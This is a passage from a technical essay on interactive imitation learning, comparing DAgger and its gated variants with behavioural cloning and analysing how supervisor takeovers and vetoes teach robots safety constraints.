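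The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner uses its previous guess as an input to the next. A model trained with DAgger identified 85.5% of characters correctly, compared with 83.6% for one that was always given the correct previous letter during training and 82% for one that treated each letter separately.

In these comparisons, DAgger's data differed from the cloning data in where the states came from and in who chose the actions that led to them. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) isolates the value of the states more directly by giving both methods the same number of labels. In its experiment, a robot learned from a teacher policy to retrieve objects. With 26,373 labels, cloning the teacher's demonstrations succeeded 66.7% of the time, while DAgger, which used labels on states the learner had visited,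 succeeded 87.8% of the time. With 111,555 labels, cloning reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%.

### Labels close to a limit

DAgger's main advantage for learning constraints is that its labels come from the states the learner reaches. A robot that keeps drifting towards a forbidden tile will collect labels near that tile, whereas an efficient demonstrator might never pass it. But the robot has to go there to get those labels, and in the basic algorithm nobody stops it, so it may enter the tile while gathering data. A high β makes this less likely in the early rounds. Later variants such as HG-DAgger let a person take over.

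The learner may also be unable to tell from a label whether it was allowed to be in the labeled state. After the owner's five-move walk, the robot knew that B1, C1 or both were forbidden, and B1 had a 5/8 chance of being forbidden. Suppose the robot then moves onto B1 by mistake, and its owner later labels that state with the move she would make from there. The quickest way to the goal is right if C1 is allowed, and up through B2 if C1 is forbidden. Her label therefore depends on C1, and she would give the same one whether or not B1 was forbidden.

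If she labels the state "right", C1 must be allowed, so the robot can infer that B1 caused the detour, as it could from her errand to fetch a cup from C1. If she labels it "up", C1 is forbidden and the chance that B1 is forbidden falls to 2/5, even though the robot was standing on B1 and her label was correct.

Behavioural cloning on the enlarged dataset teaches the learner to move up from A1 and, if it ever reaches B1, to leave by the recommended route, without drawing either conclusion. This training may be enough for safe behaviour on familiar errands, but it provides no list of forbidden tiles to apply to an errand with a different goal.

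### Is behavioural cloning enough?

The gap between T² and T was long the main theoretical argument for asking the expert again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap came from how earlier proofs measured error. Those proofs start from the error rate per step, which allows mistakes in up to a fraction Tε of runs. Foster and colleagues instead bound the fraction of runs that contain any mistake.

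They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/π(a | s)) over the demonstrator's actions and so heavily penalises a policy that considers any of those actions unlikely. Suppose there are n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. If J now stands for expected reward and R for the range of the total reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ

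J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not include T, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most 8.5% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than its square.

The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions, so demonstrations are enough to estimate it.

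The same reasoning limits how often the learner can break a safety constraint. If the expert never breaks the constraint, the learner can break it only in a run where it departs from what the expert would do, which is at most 8.5% of runs under the conditions of the example. Lowering that bound to one run in a thousand would take about 85,000 demonstrations. The true number could be much lower, but the calculation shows that a learner can perform well on average and still be far from complying reliably.

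Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this result in general. For any number of demonstrations n and any task length T, they constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which every method loses at least an amount proportional to T/n, even if it can query the expert and mistakes are easy to undo. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with task length. The loss grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert.

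The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If each step has its own policy, the number of candidates grows with T and DAgger regains an advantage. The paper also gives an example in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but the second step can easily make up for a mistake. DAgger learns that task from a few runs, while cloning needs many demonstrations of the difficult first action.

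Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object to counting whole trajectories, as Foster and colleagues do, because an interactive learner can ask about single states. Their version of DAgger asks for one label per run, at a state drawn from that run. After N labels, its loss is at most proportional to uT/N, where u measures lost reward instead of added cost. Cloning from the same number of labelled states has a bound proportional to RT/N, so interaction has the better bound if u is much smaller than R. Ignoring constants, if R = 100 and u = 3, interaction keeps its advantage until an interactive label costs about 33 times as much as a demonstrated one. In tests on four simulated robots, their method often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The experts in these tests were neural networks,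 so the results do not show how much more a person's interactive labels would cost.

Continuous actions pose a more fundamental problem. A learner can match the action "left" exactly, but it cannot be expected to match a steering angle of 12.37 degrees, so it will disagree with the expert in every run and the symmetry argument no longer helps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some problems the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with T, even in stable systems, where small disturbances die out by themselves. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the feedback that stabilises one would destabilise the other.

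Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem without interaction, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. If the system is unstable, however, no method that relies only on the expert's trajectories can rule out exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the intuition that a good fit to demonstrations shows only that the learner matches the expert near the demonstrated path.

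*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can still grow with sequence length if no candidate policy matches the expert, for example because the expert has information that the learner lacks. The paper's lower bound covers every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including online methods such as DAgger. DAgger may still suffer less in practice. In partially observable tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error depended strongly on length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger.

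The other reply doesn't assume that the expert is faultless. If a demonstrator makes a mistake, the rest of the demonstration continues from it, which can make the whole trajectory unreliable as training data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that a learner can avoid learning from such trajectories by asking for advice at individual states.

Foster and colleagues' result therefore undermines the claim that cloning must fail on long tasks, but interaction can still help. People who teach robots often use continuous controls, make occasional slips and notice things that the robot's sensors miss. Each of these violates an assumption behind the favourable bound for cloning.

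### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If a typical stop lasts twenty steps, this rule is wrong only at the start, when the light is still off, and at the end, when the driver has just released the pedal. When the network drives, it never starts to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network whose input excludes the dashboard has to detect the pedestrian, and it drives better.

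Extra information made driving worse in a more realistic test too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang's group, which trained identical networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without the car's past positions as input. The network that received past positions predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance, averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

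DAgger helps because the learner's mistakes lead it to states where the cause of braking is present without the symptom. A car that has learned to brake only when the light is on approaches a pedestrian with the light off and fails to brake. The expert labels that state "brake" and gives every later state the same label until the car stops. The dataset now contains many states in which braking is right and the light is off, so the learned rule no longer fits. More demonstrations could in principle reveal the same thing, since each stop begins with the light off. But in de Haan and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed completely.

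They also developed a way to choose which states to ask the expert about. If a state has n variables, and each may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible explanations of the expert's behaviour. They trained one network with random subsets of the variables hidden, so that it contained a policy for each explanation. They then ran a mixture of these policies, asked the expert about the states where the policies disagreed most, and kept the explanation that best fit the answers.

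In two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes after few queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in one task and tens of thousands in the other. But on Atari games, the expert's answers did not help. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert was a poor substitute for the game's score, and they had more success when they used the score to choose among the explanations.

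The problem has many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat the previous action because demonstrators usually repeat an action for several steps. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the cause is causal confusion or covariate shift. It describes expert queries as a general but expensive remedy, and says that nobody has shown a more specialised fix to work beyond the form of the problem it was designed for.

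Low error on demonstrations can therefore be misleading about whether a policy has learned a safety constraint. A policy that copies nearly every braking action may have learned nothing about pedestrians, and testing it on more demonstrations from the same driver would probably not reveal this.

### Language models as experts

Labelling every state is much easier for a program than for a person. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) applied the DAgger loop to distillation, in which a small language model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training the student on text the teacher wrote is behavioural cloning. With DAgger, the student writes some of the text itself and learns from the teacher's choice of next token at each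 point.

Lin and colleagues kept a mixing parameter, which sets how often the student trains on existing text instead of its own. They replaced the data in each batch instead of storing it all, because each round of training on a growing dataset takes more computation than the last. Their students scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on standard measures of translation and summary quality than students trained without a teacher, and also outperformed students trained on the teacher's text.

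The approach works only if the teacher can continue sensibly from the student's mistakes. This was tested first on a translation task, where the student scored 28.6 alone and the teacher 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the student had begun, the score was 31.4, which closed about half of the gap. This result roughly indicates how recoverable the student's errors are, which is what u measures in DAgger's bound.

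Researchers now call this approach on-policy distillation, because the training text comes from the student's current policy. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version scores only the token that the student actually chose. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) gives the score as

log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher's probability for that token and π is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is about −3.9, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token again in the same context.

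Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* motivates the method as DAgger does, by explaining that students trained only on a teacher's text learn in the contexts the teacher reaches rather than those they reach themselves. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the company matched the results of reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation. The teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a model one score for a whole answer.

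*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that produce text by filling in masked tokens. It describes its training loss as an instance of DAgger and derives the same reduction in error, from order T²ε to order Tε. The theoretical explanation is less settled for ordinary language models. They choose from a fixed list of tokens and use the same parameters at every step, as Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning assumes. But a small student may be unable to represent its teacher, which Rohatgi and colleagues give as an example of the mismatch that makes errors grow with length.

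A teacher with higher benchmark scores does not always help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher need compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student has not already met in training.

Unlike a DAgger label, the teacher's score evaluates the student's own choice, which matters for constraints. In the floor example, the owner's label gave the right move from B1 but no judgment of the move that had taken the robot there. A strongly negative score means the teacher would probably have avoided the student's action, but it doesn't show whether the action is forbidden or just unusual. A harmless synonym that the teacher rarely uses can receive the same −3.9 as a dangerous instruction.

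## Who decides when the human takes over

People find it hard to give DAgger good labels when the learner is a moving machine. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. After the first round, a pilot's joystick commands went into the dataset but did not steer the drone. Unable to see the effect of these commands, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and performance could fall quickly once the learner copied this. The pilot also reacted late when the drone swerved. The researchers added a line to the video showing where each command would have led, and let the pilot label the footage afterwards at a third of normal speed.

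The pilot could also take over or force an emergency landing to limit crashes, so the data came only from flight that the pilot considered safe. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

Even when there is no risk of a crash, people can give poor labels if they aren't controlling the robot. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by steering it and by labelling its own attempts afterwards. After 60 trajectories, policies trained on the steering demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on labels succeeded 40% of the time. The labels were often inconsistent because people had to guess what a command would have done. In simulated grid worlds where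 a program acted as the supervisor, the two kinds of data worked equally well for a sufficiently flexible learner.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that constant labelling soon exhausts a human driver. Replacing the driver with a program isn't always easy, because the program would need a good action for every state the learner might reach (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*).

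DAgger randomly decides at each step whether the human has control, with a probability set by its mixing parameter β. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers experience this as a lag in the steering and change how they drive. Raising β gives the driver more control but also makes the method more like behavioural cloning.

Later methods instead give the human supervisor control for whole stretches. The gate is the rule for when a stretch begins. In human-gated methods the supervisor applies the rule, and in robot-gated methods the learner's software does.

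### Human gating with HG-DAgger

In Kelly and colleagues' method, the learner drives until the supervisor sees it leave the set of states she considers safe, which they call the permitted set P. She then takes the wheel, drives back into P and returns control. If g(s) is 1 when state s lies outside P and 0 otherwise, the action at each step is

g(s) · π_H(s) + (1 − g(s)) · π(o)

where π_H is the supervisor's policy and π is the learner's. The learner acts on an observation o, which may contain less information than the supervisor has. The algorithm stores the pair (o, π_H(s)) only when g(s) = 1. It adds these pairs to an initial set of demonstrations and retrains the policy after each round. The demonstrations teach the normal route and the takeovers teach the way back to it.

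Nobody writes P down, so Kelly and colleagues estimate it from the takeovers. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task, and its "doubt" measures how much the networks' proposed actions vary. The algorithm logs the doubt at each takeover, then sets a threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the later takeovers involve policies closest to the finished one. States with doubt up to τ form the estimated safe set. Kelly and colleagues use this set to assess the trained policy and leave its use as an automatic gate to future work.

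Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. All policies began with 10,000 labels from demonstrations, and each method then added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more often. They suspect that the perceived lag made the driver's labels worse.

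The learned threshold also separated safer states from more dangerous ones. When the trained policy started inside the estimated safe set, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. When it started outside, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre.

On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues present the result as a reason for further testing.

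### Disagreement and doubt

A human gate requires someone to watch all the time, even when the learner makes no mistakes. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses a second network, the safety policy, which doesn't need to ask the expert and predicts from the camera image when the learner would depart from the expert. The safety policy called for a handover if it predicted that the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that it marked about a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe. The expert labeled only the states that the safety policy flagged.

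In the SafeDAgger experiments, the expert was a program that knew the positions of all the cars in a racing simulator. When the safety policy decided who drove, even a learner trained only by cloning the expert completed its test laps, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on an empty track and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner completed the laps without the expert. Plain DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labels.

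Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that any single limit on disagreement between learner and expert will be too strict far from danger and too loose near it. Their gate lets the learner act only if its action is close to the expert's and the variance across its ensemble is low. They assume that experts avoid dangerous places, so unfamiliar states, where the variance is high, are more likely to be near danger.

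Menda and colleagues compared the variance rule with the disagreement rule on a simulated pendulum, letting the learner act in the same share of states under each. The variance rule kept the learner close to labeled states. The disagreement rule let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it happened to agree with the expert. The gate doesn't save the expert any work, because the expert supplies an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes. Menda and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat familiar states as safe and give no method for choosing the thresholds.

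On the four-by-four floor, familiarity is a weak guide to which tiles are permitted. After the owner's five-move walk, ten tiles are unfamiliar. B1 and C1 are each forbidden with probability 5/8 and the other eight with probability 1/4, so on average 3.25 of the ten are forbidden. If the robot asked for help on every unfamiliar tile, about two-thirds of its requests would be about permitted tiles. A gate that checks only the current state would also respond too late, because the robot would already be on the tile.

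*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses variance to reduce the number of labels needed, without handing control to the expert. The learner completes its run, and the expert then labels only the states where the network's outputs vary most. The method measures this variance by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which avoids training several networks. In a car-racing game, labelling 20% of the states led to a successful lap in every trial, compared with 40% of trials with randomly chosen states. On the simulated half cheetah, DADAgger performed similarly to DAgger with 10% as many labels, although neither method matched the expert.

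Sometimes the variants of the network all agreed on a wrong action, so DADAgger requested no label and could repeat the mistake. When Haridas and colleagues started with no demonstrations, 30 of 50 rounds ended in similar failures, and they think such agreement may have been the cause.

### Novelty, risk and progress

Some familiar states still demand precision, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine the novelty of a state, measured by ensemble variance, with an estimate of risk:

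Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, discounted for each step of delay. The robot requests help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that the same share of previously visited states exceeds it. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median. This exit rule is strict so that interventions are fewer but longer.

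In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger's gate reduced its successes to 49. When a surgical robot had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

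Whether this reduced the human's work depends on how long each switch takes. During training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 1.49 and 20.3 for HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues measure burden as the number of interventions times the sum of the switching delay L and the actions per intervention. This gives 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger is less work only if a switch takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula doesn't count the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

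The need to watch the robots mattered more when Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to each supervise three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, where the robots request help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks while the supervisor played a memory game between requests. With HG-DAgger, where the supervisor watches and decides when to take over, they completed an average of 5.1, even though the supervisor had nothing else to do.

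A newer gate, *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), uses a general-purpose model to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. It calls a human if the estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or stays flat for a longer period. The same settings work across tasks and don't need adjusting when the policy changes. On four real tasks, two rounds of corrections raised the average success rate from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gate calls for help only after signs of failure appear, which makes it less suitable where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also takes into account whether help is likely to improve the robot's progress and the operator's skill level.

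### The adaptive intervention mechanism

A gate based on variance may keep asking about states the learner has mastered and stay silent in familiar states where it is wrong. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead train the gate to imitate a human's decisions to intervene. Their method, AIM, works as follows:

1. The supervisor watches the first two runs and takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. The algorithm stores her steps and the learner's separately.
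2. It trains a network Q(s, a) to score how likely she would be to intervene. In each state where she acted, the target is −1 for her action a_h. For the learner's current action a_r, the target is +1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance ε.
3. A further training term passes scores backwards in time, so an action that leads towards a likely intervention also receives a high score.
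4. The learner asks for help when Q(s, a_r) exceeds a threshold β, which the algorithm sets at the level that 5% of the learner's stored states exceed.
5. The supervisor keeps control until the learner's proposed action is within ε of hers. The algorithm sets ε to their average squared distance on her data.
6. The algorithm retrains the policy on her actions, updates Q and β, and continues.

The full loss for Q is

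E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[1(‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε) · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²] + E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Once the learner agrees with the supervisor in a state, the middle term becomes zero there. The first term then pulls the score towards −1, and the requests should become rarer. The threshold can fall along with the scores, though, so lower scores don't guarantee fewer requests.

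Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator, using a trained neural network in place of a human expert. Each method could use about 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For human-gated methods, this included every step the expert watched, while for robot-gated methods it included only the steps in which the expert acted.

| Method | Steps with expert actions | Total steps | Success on new maps |
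|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded 84% of the time. In a second task, navigating through rooms, AIM reached 63% with 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000. Cai and colleagues report an overall improvement of 40% over ThriftyDAgger in both the human effort spent on takeovers and the speed of learning. On a simple test road, after 2,000 training steps, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps it had stopped requesting help, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting it near the obstacles.

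The comparison with HG-DAgger is less clear. AIM received about twice as many expert actions and almost four times as much driving experience, because a step of watching counted the same toward the budget as a step of steering. If watching is easier than steering, the saving is smaller. Much of AIM's advantage also comes from a term that passes scores backwards in time, since its success rate fell to 57% without it. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert acts correctly and ran no tests with people, so their results don't show how well the gate would work with a supervisor who takes over late or inconsistently.

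### Hazards that a gate misses

A human gate fails when the supervisor doesn't notice the danger. Suppose the learner is driving a car towards a bend with black ice on it. The road looks wet rather than icy, so the supervisor doesn't take over, and the car slides. She may then grab the wheel, but HG-DAgger stores nothing from the approach, so the next policy may enter the bend just as fast. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. A supervisor who is inattentive or responsible for several machines will miss more dangers.

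A robot gate fails when the learner is confidently wrong. Suppose a kitchen robot has seen people put only metal pans on a hob, and someone gives it a plastic bowl of similar shape and colour. Every network in its ensemble proposes putting the bowl on the hob, so the variance is low. The robot doesn't ask for help, and the bowl melts. Cai and colleagues recorded a similar failure in their simulator when a car in front turned sharply. The expert judged an intervention necessary, but the ensemble's variance didn't indicate that one was needed.

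Some robot gates would miss a violation even if their estimates were perfect, because they measure success at the task rather than whether an action is permitted. Suppose B1 is forbidden but C1 is not, and ThriftyDAgger discounts by 0.9 per move. The forbidden direct route reaches the goal in three moves, so its risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. The permitted detour takes five moves, so its risk is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, and the gate would be more likely to interrupt the robot there. Reward-DAgger would probably miss the violation too, since the robot makes steady progress as it crosses B1. SafeDAgger and AIM compare the learner's actions with the expert's, so they could learn to request help before the robot enters B1, but only if the training data show that the expert would choose differently at that point.

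ThriftyDAgger therefore did better than HG-DAgger at completing tasks, but this is little evidence of which gate better prevents violations. A system can also use both kinds of gate. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which either the human or the learner could start a handover. Such a system misses only the hazards that both overlook, but it still needs someone to watch.

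### What the policy learns from a takeover

These methods train the policy only on the actions that the expert takes or supplies, whoever starts the handover. HG-DAgger also uses the moment of takeover to set its doubt threshold, and AIM uses the human's interventions to train its gate, but neither trains the policy to recognise that its own behaviour led to the takeover. In the rally example, the learner would receive three seconds of correct braking and steering, but no sign that it had entered the bend too fast. Training on recovery data alone can provably fail to produce a good policy. Using a gate doesn't require researchers to limit the training in this way. As *Physical AI* notes, they can select and weight intervention records afterwards, whoever requested the help.

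Suppose the robot has learned from the owner's five-move walk and tries to move right from A1. She stops it and steers it up to A2. HG-DAgger stores the pair (A1, up), which the robot already had from her demonstration. If she intervenes only to keep the robot off forbidden tiles, the stop also raises the probability that B1 is forbidden from 5/8 to 1, but the policy's training data don't include that information.

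## How much information a veto carries

When the owner stopped the robot from moving right out of A1, she showed it that B1 was forbidden, but HG-DAgger stored only the move up that followed. Information theory gives a way to measure what the stop itself was worth. An event to which the learner gave probability p carries

log₂(1/p)

bits of information, a quantity also called its surprise. A fair coin toss carries one bit, a certain event carries none, and each halving of the probability adds a bit.

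A supervisor who can only stop the learner or leave it alone gives one of two signals at each decision. If she vetoes a share p of decisions and the learner knows nothing else that would help it predict them, the average information per decision is the binary entropy:

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Veto rate | Bits in one veto | Bits in one silence | Average bits per decision |
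|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 3% | 5.06 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Each veto is more informative when vetoes are rare, but the average information per decision falls because almost every decision gets no veto, as the learner expected. At a veto rate of 1%, about 12 decisions give the learner as much information as one coin toss.

These averages are upper limits, which the learner reaches only if the supervisor vetoes every violation and nothing else. If half of the actions are forbidden and she misjudges one action in ten, the learner gains 0.53 bits per decision instead of 1. A supervisor who vetoed half of all actions at random would still produce one bit per decision, but the learner would learn nothing about the constraint.

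### The floor in bits

On the four-by-four floor, each unknown tile starts with a 1/4 chance of being forbidden. If the robot tries to enter one and a faultless supervisor vetoes the move, the robot gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she stays silent, it gains log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits, so the average is 0.81 bits per attempt. With a supervisor who overlooks one forbidden tile in five, the average drops to 0.54 bits, and a tile she lets the robot enter still has a 1 in 16 chance of being forbidden.

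The owner's five-move detour carries more. It shows that four tiles in row 2 are permitted, which is worth 4 × 0.42 = 1.66 bits. It also changes the probabilities for B1 and C1. To measure a change of belief, take log₂ of each new probability divided by the old one, and average the results using the new probabilities. The detour doubled the probability that only B1 is forbidden, doubled it for only C1, and quadrupled it for both, so the gain is

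3/8 · log₂ 2 + 3/8 · log₂ 2 + 1/4 · log₂ 4 = 1.25 bits

The total is 2.9 bits. The first 1.66 require only that the owner kept to permitted tiles, while the other 1.25 require assuming that she takes the shortest allowed route.

The robot now expects a veto with probability 5/8 if it tries to enter B1, so a veto would carry only 0.68 bits. The robot would learn that B1 is forbidden, and the chance that C1 is forbidden would fall from 5/8 to 2/5, because B1 alone is enough to explain the detour. Silence would carry 1.42 bits, about twice as much, because the robot would learn that B1 is allowed and C1 is forbidden.

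A demonstration can therefore carry more bits than a veto, but more than half of the bits in this demonstration are about tiles the robot is allowed to use. A veto directly identifies a tile it is not allowed to use. One supervised attempt to enter B3 would show whether the robot is allowed there, which no number of walks to D1 could do. But if the robot only repeats the owner's walk, a faultless supervisor never stops it and it learns nothing new.

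### What a correction adds

A supervisor who takes over also chooses actions, and each choice can carry up to log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of available actions. This maximum is 2 bits for four directions of movement and about 6.6 bits for a steering wheel with 100 distinguishable positions. A three-second takeover of that steering wheel, recorded ten times a second, can carry at most about 200 bits, but the real figure is much lower because successive steering angles are so similar.

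Most of these bits describe how to fix the problem. The rally driver's braking and steering show how to get from the edge of the track back to the middle, but they might look much the same whether the driver tolerates a gap of one metre from the edge or half a metre. Sometimes a correction adds no information to the veto, as when the owner vetoed the move right from A1 and then steered the robot up to A2.

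A count of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind of feedback narrows the range of possible reward functions. They used simulated teachers that made no mistakes and rewards that were weighted sums of known features. They treated an emergency stop as a judgment that staying where the robot halted is at least as good as carrying on.

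After five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the narrowest range and stops left the widest. A demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative at each state along the route, while a stop compares only two outcomes. A stop also involves only the features of places on one trajectory, so it gives no information about how they compare with places elsewhere. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of trajectories narrowed the range most, and stops still narrowed it least.

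In a grid world with lava, stops produced better policies than comparisons did when the algorithm chose its queries at random. The stops were concentrated where the robot was about to enter lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. A signal can thus carry little information about the reward function as a whole but a good deal about the main danger. But Larian and colleagues gave lava a weight of −8, so their learner was estimating a penalty and not a strict limit.

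*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback that is not enough to learn a reward model by itself. In the lava experiment, however, stops alone were enough for near-optimal behaviour on unseen layouts, as long as the algorithm chose informative layouts for training. It needed on average 12 layouts with stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

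### Finding the step that led to the stop

A veto doesn't show which step was the mistake. If each of the last ten steps is equally likely to be the mistake, the learner needs another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information to identify it. Working out how much each step contributed to an outcome is called credit assignment.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem by modelling the supervisor. They assume that she looks ahead and stops a learner with policy π in state s with probability

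P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α · E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)])

Here c is the danger of each action, and the sum is the danger she expects if the learner continues. The numbers α and γ describe how cautious she is, and the larger they are, the earlier she intervenes.

Suppose a learner is heading straight for a hazard with a danger of 1, and nothing else is dangerous. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the values in their simulation, the probability of a stop is 10% when the hazard is ten steps away, 28% at five steps and 55% at one step. If she decides independently at each step, she has a 97% chance of stopping the learner over the ten steps, and a 59% chance of stopping it while the hazard is at least six steps away. If the learner marked only the place where it was stopped as dangerous, it would usually mark a harmless place.

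Poletti and colleagues' learner uses Bayesian inference to find danger values that make the observed stops likely. It also treats runs without a stop as evidence of safety. In a simulation with five hazards, the learner earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so the result shows only that the inference works when the model of the supervisor is right. The learner also subtracts the estimated danger from its reward, which turns the constraint back into a penalty.

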